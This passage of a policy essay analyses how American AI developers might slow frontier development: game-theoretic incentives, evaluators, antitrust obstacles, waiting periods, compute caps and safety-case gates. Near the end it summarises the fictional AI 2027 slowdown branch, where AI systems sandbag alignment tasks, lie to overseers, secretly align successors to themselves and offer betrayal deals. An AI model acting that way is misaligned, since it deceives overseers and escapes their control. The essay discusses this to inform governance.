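Suppose racing while the rival slows is worth 3. A developer that expects its rival to slow then does best by slowing too, because slowing together is worth 4. Penalties are unnecessary if each developer has good reason to believe the other will slow. If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

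That threshold is low for a developer with one rival, but it rises with the number of rivals. If one developer refusing to slow down is enough to make the arrangement fail, a developer with three rivals needs all of them to slow down. If each is 80% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is only 51%. A group of four therefore needs much stronger evidence about each member than a pair does.

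Now suppose that the payoff for racing against a slow rival is 5. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, because 5 beats 4 if the rival slows and 1 beats 0 if it races. Proof that the rival has slowed no longer helps, since it only confirms that racing would bring an advantage. A penalty of more than 1 for racing makes slowing the better choice in both cases. If the penalty falls only on a developer that breaks the deal while the other keeps it, it remains stable for both to race, and the two still need to trust each other.

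Repetition can partly replace a penalty. If the developers face this choice repeatedly, and one act of racing ends cooperation for good, a developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 3 in every later round. Cooperating is then the better choice as long as each round counts for at least a quarter as much as the one before. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that threshold rises to a half. Fast detection therefore helps even in the harder game, but only if there are later rounds. A developer that expects one more burst of automated research to settle the race has little reason to care about losses after that.

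Axios and Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* both call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing even if it knows the others will slow down. But Martin describes companies that want assurance that the others would not take advantage of their restraint, and assurance is enough by itself only if each company prefers to slow down when the others do. Anthropic implied that it has this preference when it wrote that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. Unfortunately, a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same offer, because it too gains when its rivals slow down.

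The temptation seems large. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. But a disaster caused by one company's model would hurt all of them, and so would the regulation that followed. The payoff is probably closer to 3 while models are weak enough that a short lead wins only some customers, and closer to 5 once a short lead might be decisive. If so, promises would be easiest to keep early on, when alignment work least needs the extra time.

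### What the models of races add

The best-known formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first circulated in 2013. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, which they call enmity, is how much a team minds losing.

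Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower could instead snatch the win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about that much to it. It has no reason to do so as long as:

s ≤ Δ/e

The size of the leader's lead therefore limits how safe it can be. An enmity of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster. At that level, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can have a safety of at most 0.2, and a disaster follows four times out of five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.4. If it falls to 0.2, the lead no longer limits safety. Arrangements that let the loser share in the benefits lower enmity, so they make a race safer even if they do not slow it.

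Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger tends to grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. In the extreme case, two teams know they are level, so the lead in the formula is zero and neither has room for any safety precautions. This is a problem for plans that rely on openness. It is not an argument against telling rivals whether a company is keeping its commitments, because their model does not include commitments, but it is a reason to report compliance separately from the capabilities of the newest AI system.

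In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identify conditions that make cooperation more likely, and these closely match the numbers in the example. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other (a high *p*), when mutual restraint is worth a lot (the 4), when a company loses little by being the only one to show restraint (the 0), when it gains little by cheating (the 3 or 5), and when everyone does badly if no company shows restraint (the 1). Policy can influence any of these conditions. For instance, the American government could raise the 0 by promising contracts to companies that slow down.

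*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) models developers who can choose whether to make safety commitments. In a short race for supremacy, these commitments led to good outcomes across the scenarios considered, provided that other developers or an institution punished those who broke them. Joining the White House accord is also voluntary, but the accord has no penalty for companies that break their commitments.

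### What embedded evaluators can check

Companies would learn from evaluators whether their rivals had slowed, and Amodei considers these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. In his proposed first step, a team from an organisation such as METR would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

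Evaluators with an employee's access should be able to confirm facts that leave a trace, such as whether a training run has stopped, how much computing power each project uses, when a model finished training and when researchers first used it to build the next one. They could also report promptly. When Anthropic and OpenAI paused in 2026, outsiders learned weeks late that Anthropic had stopped and that OpenAI had started again. An evaluator in each company could have told the other company within a day.

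Sorting research by purpose would be harder. A method that makes training more efficient might be used in an alignment experiment and later to train a larger model, so if only capability research were limited, companies would be tempted to relabel their projects. Researchers would also keep having ideas during a pause, which evaluators could not record. Evaluators would also miss work done on computers they don't know about, although a company would have difficulty hiding a large training run from its own finance department.

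Evaluators are least reliable at judging whether a model is misaligned, which is the question that matters most for safety. METR staff who reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Better access would help evaluators find hidden problems in the evidence, but nobody yet has a dependable test for misalignment. Evaluators can therefore confirm that a two-month delay took place much more confidently than they can confirm that the model is safe at the end of it.

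Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators whom an AI company invites in can embarrass it with a bad report, which may matter now that Anthropic has shareholders. But they cannot fine the company or stop a training run, and the company could ask them to leave.

Karpf is right about the harder game but too pessimistic about the easier one, in which each company would slow down if the others did. In that game, the companies lack only a trustworthy observer. For evaluators to fill that role, they must be free to tell the other companies what they find. A company deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain would be unlikely to accept evidence that the other party can veto, as Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review.

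### The antitrust problem

American companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. AI developers compete largely on how good their models are, so an agreement to improve them more slowly can harm customers much as an agreement to produce less can. Courts condemn the most obvious restraints, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge any other restraint under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

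Safety is hard to place on either side of that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. An AI company that defends a joint slowdown by saying racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

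*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume after researchers have studied the capability and put adequate precautions in place. This is close to what iterative alignment needs, because all the developers can learn from one company's failure without any of them gaining ground in the meantime.

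Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first and loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure makes it do so. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under set conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and all pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth and strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pauses. They thought the idea promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

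A slowdown agreed between developers carries the most antitrust risk. Using a common auditor may not remove that risk, since courts can find that competitors conspired through an intermediary. A company can safely slow its work on its own or to comply with a statute. But when companies coordinate voluntarily, the firmer their promises to each other, the more those promises look like an illegal agreement.

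On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX) over an alleged pact to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the rivals' endorsements as acceptance, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

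Much of the plaintiffs' material came from the companies themselves. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They are far from certain to win, since public agreement with an essay is not necessarily a contract to follow it, and "working with" a rival on safety could mean sharing methods for containing models.

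The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest ways to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Most of the antitrust specialists polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Another wanted binding regulation in advance, arguing that the developers had already shown that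 their incentives do not keep anyone safe.

A review letter would probably be enough for sharing safety research or agreeing on test methods. It would do less for an agreed limit on the speed of development, because it states only what the Justice Department intends to do and does not stop customers from suing. A signing ceremony at the White House would not stop them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that companies in an oil-buying scheme were not immune even though officials had known of it and tacitly approved it. Although the coordination is supposed to be voluntary, the developers would need Congress to exempt them or to order the slowdown before they could slow down together without fear of triple damages.

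### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

The administration accuses leading companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they want to stop others from catching up. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, so the industry should not be in charge of restraining itself.

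Amodei openly says that one attraction of coordinated pacing is that companies gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the proposal easier for them to accept, but it is also a reason for suspicion.

Part of the reply is that the charge applies to only some kinds of slowdown. A limit on only the most capable models shrinks the leader's advantage, because the leader has to wait while followers keep improving. A limit on everyone's rate of progress keeps the leading companies in the same order, which hurts whoever is second. Expensive audits and security rules that apply to every developer help incumbents most, since a large company can spread the cost over far more customers. The accord's four layers are of this last kind, although the accord does not require small developers to follow them.

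The July statement also counts against the simplest form of the charge. Its signatories include senior people at companies that were behind, and they asked the government to develop the tools instead of asking for permission to agree among themselves. Anthropic also delayed its own pretraining run without waiting for its rivals. A company interested only in protecting its position would not have started by delaying its own work, though critics can fairly answer that a leader loses little by waiting six weeks.

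The companies' self-interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason not to let them settle the terms in private, where they would be deciding both how dangerous their products are and how much competition they should face. A public body could set a limit that exempts small developers and ends on a fixed date, and could forbid any discussion of prices or products. Those conditions would not reduce safety. If companies resisted them, critics would have better evidence of self-interest than anything in Amodei's essay.

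### How much time the companies could gain

Nothing the companies have signed adds any time for alignment work. If they did agree on a limit, they could still gain substantial time. A company that slows down alone can use only its lead over its nearest American competitor. If all the American developers slow down together, they can use their lead over China, which the AI Futures Project estimates at about six months.

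Six months matches the delay in the opening example when research runs at double speed and half of each alignment cycle is sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has already roughly doubled. On those assumptions, an agreement among a handful of American companies would be enough at today's pace, if they were willing to use up the whole lead. At a tenfold speed-up, six months would fall well short, and the companies would also need China to slow down.

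The agreement would have to include every American developer close to the frontier. The September endorsements came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Meta later signed the accord, but the accord sets no speed limit. Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist signed in July, is not a party to the accord.

If one developer is six months behind and refuses to join while the others slow to half speed, it gains half a month on them every month and catches up after a year. That is a useful amount of time, and the others could return to full speed before the year was over if they saw that it was about to catch up. A developer that refused when it was only one month behind would catch up in two months, and under a voluntary agreement the others could respond only by racing again.

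## Legal speed limits on using AI to build AI

A law could bind an American developer that refused to slow down, and companies that slowed down to obey it would not have to fear antitrust suits. Lawmakers would have to choose what to limit. They could make companies wait before using a new model in research, cap the computing power they use for research, or require independent reviewers to accept a company's safety case before it continues.

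No such limit is in force, and the proposals are some way from being bills. Amodei describes the one he published on 30 November as an early outline of possible legislation, and Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework by 15 January. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the details now, politicians will resort to blunt measures later, such as shutting down a lab or two or telling chief executives that recursive self-improvement is banned.

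### Amodei's outline for a bill

Amodei lists five principles. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing the frontier more generally. Through a defined administrative process, the government could also block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

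In a passage that *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes in full, Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its successor, which then builds its own, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks a ban on all AI help would go too far, because companies have used AI for years for unremarkable jobs such as writing data-filtering code.

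Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Most of the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors that Amodei's outline needs do not exist yet, a weakness the Institute for Security and Technology also found in OpenAI's June framework. For instance, someone would have to decide when a model's capabilities are "significantly greater".

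### How a waiting period adds up

During the wait, the company can sell the new model and keep training others, but its capability researchers have to work with an older model. As a simplified example, suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. If six more generations separate today's models from a dangerous one, and the wait applies to each, they lose 120 days in total. If each wait is 14 days instead, they lose about 28 days in total.

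If models start to arrive faster than the waits expire, researchers would be working two generations behind and would lose more than half of each day instead of a third. A waiting period therefore slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid should expect the rule to cause little delay.

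An auditor would have to know when each model finished training and which model every research job used. The finish date is easy to record, but companies keep improving models after the main training run and might release many small upgrades that each fell short of "significantly greater". Checking which model each job used requires seeing the research jobs across the whole company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run the restricted model on chips the auditors did not know about. It could also do the research through customers' accounts and bring the results back inside, or use a competitor's public model. He concludes that even a rule about dates requires an audit of all the company's computing power.

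### What the modelling predicts

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate how long these waits would delay two milestones: AI that matches top human researchers and fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

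| Wait for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model, so they are not independent support.

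That model also depends on a contestable forecast. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed the model's assumptions about research taste so that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a better score reflects real value. AI that outperforms top experts then arrives in February 2029, compared with the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. When ronbodkin let this judgment improve as fast as the Project assumes, the date became June 2027. This one disputed assumption matters more than any of the waits in the table. In the slower scenario, a waiting period would probably add less time, but developers would also need it less.

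If the Project's median is right, Congress has very little time to require a wait. A wait that began in January would affect about six months of research before July, and one that Congress passed next summer might begin too late to delay the milestone.

Even on the generous assumptions, a 60-to-90-day wait may give alignment less time than it needs. It would provide most of the six months needed in the opening example at twice today's speed, but less than half of the 10.8 months needed at ten times.

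Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's own 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He calculates that humanity would gain 84 days if six more generations remained before AI escaped human control and all progress stopped during each wait. He compares this to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

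His sum overstates the delay the policy would cause, because research continues with the older model. In the example above, the policy delays the same six generations by only 28 days in total, and the modelling gives similar figures. Häggström is right that the step is small. Lifland views it more favourably, calling the 14 days "non-negligible" and useful practice, but he also wants a much longer period.

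Häggström argues on moral grounds that Anthropic should wait longer whatever its competitors do. Amodei would answer that a company that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI. A statute would largely settle this disagreement, because it would make every American developer wait.

### Why delaying one training run adds little

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining its next model is three times as long as its 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because researchers keep finding better algorithms and preparing better data while the run is on hold, and these improvements make up for most of the lost time once it starts.

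Lifland calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". They can cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, which was Belrose's worry about a pause. Foreign rivals can also steal them before then. Anthropic's delay still gives its security and alignment teams the full six weeks to prepare, but a law that only postponed training runs would do little to slow automated research.

### Capping the computing power for research

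*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities. The company would log every job on its chips, convert usage on different kinds of chip to a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, a cut lowers capability research from 64% of a company's computing power to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

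They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which would cover the 10.8 months in the opening example. They expect a year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

A cap takes effect at once and slows algorithmic research as well as training runs, so it leaves less of an overhang. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds another argument for a cap. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli reasons that a company with more productive researchers will also give them more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. A cap limits this extra computing power as well as AI's contribution, while a waiting period limits only the latter.

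Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If the company in the example went from 64% to 15%, it would keep about 23% of its research compute, and with the same amount of labour its progress would fall to about 52% of the old rate. But AIs that do research also run on that compute. If research labour shrank in the same proportion as compute, progress would fall to about 23% of the old rate. The more of the research AI does, the closer progress under a cap should be to that lower figure.

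A cap on the *share* of computing power loosens as the total grows. At the growth rate ronbodkin assumes, about 180% a year, 15% of the total would equal the company's original research budget after roughly 17 months. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests avoiding this by fixing the limit at 10% of what the company was spending at the end of 2026.

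Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure, but also fairly easy to game. A company might rent computers elsewhere, stockpile training data before the cap begins, or buy AI-generated data from an outside firm. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data and from training on customers' conversations. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could get past their basic audit. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

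The AI Futures Project considers caps on AI R&D compute about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). elifland and romeo were responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who would rather block the internal use of new models.

Hubinger has a good case for preferring a waiting period to a fixed cap. A fixed cap adds most of its delay while models are relatively weak, whereas a waiting period slows research more as models improve, which is when the AI Futures Project itself thinks time is most valuable. A waiting period also postpones the point at which a capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. If companies release models during the wait, the public sees them before they help build more AI. These advantages would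 be much larger with the six- and nine-month waits the Project has suggested than with a 60-day wait.

### Telling alignment work from capability work

A speed limit that also slowed alignment research would waste much of the time it gained. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, the wait Amodei proposes exempts alignment research. In the opening example, a three-month alignment cycle takes about 68 days when research runs at double speed and AI speeds up half of the cycle. Researchers could therefore finish a cycle during a 90-day wait, before the new model had helped to build its successor, but not during a 60-day wait. A fix like the one for blackmail, which took about six months to generalise, would need a far longer wait.

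As with a voluntary slowdown, the exemption would tempt companies to relabel research that improves both safety and capabilities as exempt. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This definition is safer for an auditor, but some corrected models would then count toward the company's cap. In return, the share of computing power for other research and development rises from 4% to 11% in their example. The public reports they propose would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the exempt category so outsiders could spot doubtful ones.

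In August the AI Futures Project suggested making companies publish their safety research instead of asking auditors to judge its purpose. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on research whose code and results they published, with a few approved exceptions. A company could still use this share for capabilities research, but it would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. The Project would set the minimum at about 5%, see what research resulted, and later raise it to perhaps 25%. The rule could be combined with a waiting period during which new models could help with safety research only within the published share.

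If safety research is published, a company might keep its most advanced code out of the experiments to avoid leaking it, and would then learn less about its real systems. Auditors could instead check the work in private and estimate how much any capability insights were worth to the company. That would bring back the judgment calls that publication was supposed to avoid, but it would let researchers test the models that matter most.

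In the economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a company can shift computing power from customers to safety without delaying capabilities at all. If a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, making this shift early on cuts the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

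This result counts against speed limits, since nearly all the benefit comes from more safety research rather than slower progress. But the result depends on computing power reliably producing safety knowledge. When the work has to wait for human judgment or a long experiment, as in the cycles where *a* is low, more chips help less and calendar time helps more. A 51% chance of catastrophe is also high enough to justify looking for further measures.

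### Gates that open on a safety case

Lawmakers care about risk, which waits and caps address only indirectly. Under a safety-case gate, a company would have to convince independent reviewers that its next step was safe enough, and stop if it could not. Alignment research would need no exemption in principle, because companies would need it to convince the reviewers.

In August the AI Futures Project said its ideal was a well-run version of this. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit. The Project's example limit was a 1% existential risk per company per month, at which three companies would together reach about 40% in 17 months. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per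 flight hour. The Project's numbers are only illustrative, and it says it is highly uncertain about the real ones. Its hypothetical assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% with the limit in place, while America stayed ahead of China.

A monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer a takeoff lasts. If the same three companies took 30 months and used their full allowance every month, the total risk would be about 60%. Regulators would have to tighten the limit as the takeoff lengthened, or slowing down would not make anyone safer.

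By 30 November Westover, writing for the same organisation, was arguing that safety cases should not, for now, be the main way to slow this work. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and Westover expects dangerous work would continue with their approval. METR's October review supports this worry, because its staff found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still guessed that the risk was low.

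Westover also thinks a gate takes effect too late. If companies wait until the last moment to stop, their means of stopping may prove weaker than expected. Even a perfect test of whether a model was safe to deploy would not stop a spy from stealing the model or the methods behind it. Rivals would also find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a costly slowdown now. And companies might avoid tests in which their models could misbehave, which would deprive researchers of the failures that iterative alignment depends on.

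The best reply is that a speed limit applies equally to good and bad models. If a company caught its newest model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, a 90-day rule would still let the company put that model to work on the successor on day 91, and a compute cap would only slow the work. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that a company should withdraw such a model until it has a fix. A gate could require that. It could also reward safer but more expensive designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

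Lawmakers can get much of this benefit without asking anyone to prove that a model is safe. They could combine an automatic speed limit with the power to block a model after a serious warning sign. Amodei's outline includes this blocking power, and Lifland supports it even though he expects people to contest the decisions. On present evidence, reviewers are better at recognising some dangerous models than at certifying safe ones, so the blocking power is more useful as a backstop than as the main control on speed.

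### Which limits politicians might accept

Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone who opposes strict safety requirements may still want slower progress to give institutions and cyberdefenders time to adapt and to make a harsh crackdown on the industry less likely. Limits on inputs appeal to this group. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, and David Sacks has similarly argued for using more of it to build great products. Leicht notes that cynics might add that Meta has been better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs.

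Safety gates require companies to meet substantive standards, so people who dislike regulation are less likely to accept them. They also give officials more discretion. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use vague risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a cap that applied equally to all companies would make favouritism easier to spot.

Leicht's third category is a speed limit, which caps how much progress is allowed in a given period. Amodei uses the same term for his waiting period, which restricts only one input, labour from the newest AI. A company that found a better algorithm with its old model could still advance quickly. A waiting period may be easier to pass than a cap on progress, because nobody has to agree on how to measure progress.

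Leicht would prepare all three kinds and use them in sequence. He expects Congress and the White House to be willing to constrain AI progress very soon, with or without a deal with China. President Trump's refusal in September to slow AI development counts against that prediction, though another serious incident could change the politics quickly. Leicht is more persuasive on the need to prepare. A law that relies on quarterly reports would be of little use if a company could train a new generation of models between two of them.

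### What a national law leaves open

A national law with real penalties would solve most of the problem of competition among American companies. Karpf objected that outside monitors have little effect without government penalties behind them, and a law could supply those penalties. A company that refused to slow down would be breaking the law, and the others would not have to speed up again to keep pace with it. The companies would also have much less reason to merge for safety. They would still compete for customers and duplicate some safety work, and regulators would have to inspect several companies instead of one.

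Foreign developers could continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted and gave Chinese developers less to copy. A 60-to-90-day wait would probably fit within that margin, and perhaps within the present lead of four to eight months. A 15% cap might use up nearly all of it. If China came close to catching up, the Project would let American companies speed up again. Amodei's outline would let an agency lengthen the wait, but a law that relies on a lead over China would also need a quick way to shorten it. Companies would then always have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

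America's lead depends on security as much as on speed. If Chinese spies can steal an American model soon after it exists, racing to build it gains America very little, and a slowdown that companies used to improve security could lengthen the lead. Amodei would also restrain China directly, and he supports three bills on chip controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), according to Mowshowitz. On 3 December Congress was still weighing stricter controls for its annual defence bill, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). These measures are closer to becoming law than any limit on American research.

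Lifland interprets Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees, because he thinks developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. If he is right, no American law can give them enough time, and merging the American companies would not slow their Chinese competitors either.

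## Merging the projects: the slowdown branch of AI 2027

Merging the American projects could give the combined project enough computing power to slow down and still stay ahead of a Chinese one, though it would not slow the Chinese project. The best-known account of such a merger is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its five authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and arrived at an ending in which AI kills almost everyone. They then returned to an earlier point and wrote a second ending, the slowdown branch, in which people keep control. They say this branch is not a recommendation and that they do not endorse many of the choices in it.

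The branch is still worth examining as a plan, because Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues think many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that most staff at the companies expect to sort out alignment as they go and never need to slow down. He said a smaller but significant group wants to win the race so that it can use its lead for safety.

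### The decision to slow down

The leading American developer in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work.

Agent-3, an older model that helps supervise Agent-4, then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The evidence is circumstantial, but the safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. However, DeepCent is only two months behind.

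In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's leadership. The scenario's two endings depend on the committee's vote, which is six to four in both. The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and to slow down in the other. In the first, Agent-4 secretly builds a successor to serve its own interests.

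### From the vote to the settlement

At first OpenBrain only cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. The copies then have to write to each other in English, so weaker models can read every message. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which had mostly worked out how to understand neural networks from the inside and was hiding this so that it could align the next system to itself.

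The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, whereas Agent-4 reasoned in a denser internal code that made it more capable but that nobody could read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same, but it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. It makes AI research 20 times as fast as people could manage alone, down from 70 times with Agent-4.

In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors. These companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. They accept this in exchange for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The committee now has ten to twenty members, split between technology executives and government officials.

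By December DeepCent has caught up. Diplomats discuss a joint pause, a shared international project and an international regulator, but neither country wants to be seen to give in, and they agree on nothing.

In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Hundreds more alignment researchers have joined by then. The team trained many misaligned models, read their reasoning to see how each had gone wrong, and changed the training accordingly. Iterative alignment can move this fast only because AI does all of the coding and most of the thinking. Safer-3 follows in February and makes research 200 times as fast, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model.

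Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence that arrives in April. People can no longer keep up with the research, and AI has written most of the safety case. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

The settlement comes in July. DeepCent's latest model is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House and negotiates. The two systems agree to design a third, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, and the two countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. In 2030 the AI systems help to bring down the Chinese government, and much of the world joins a federation that the United States controls.

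### What the merger contributes

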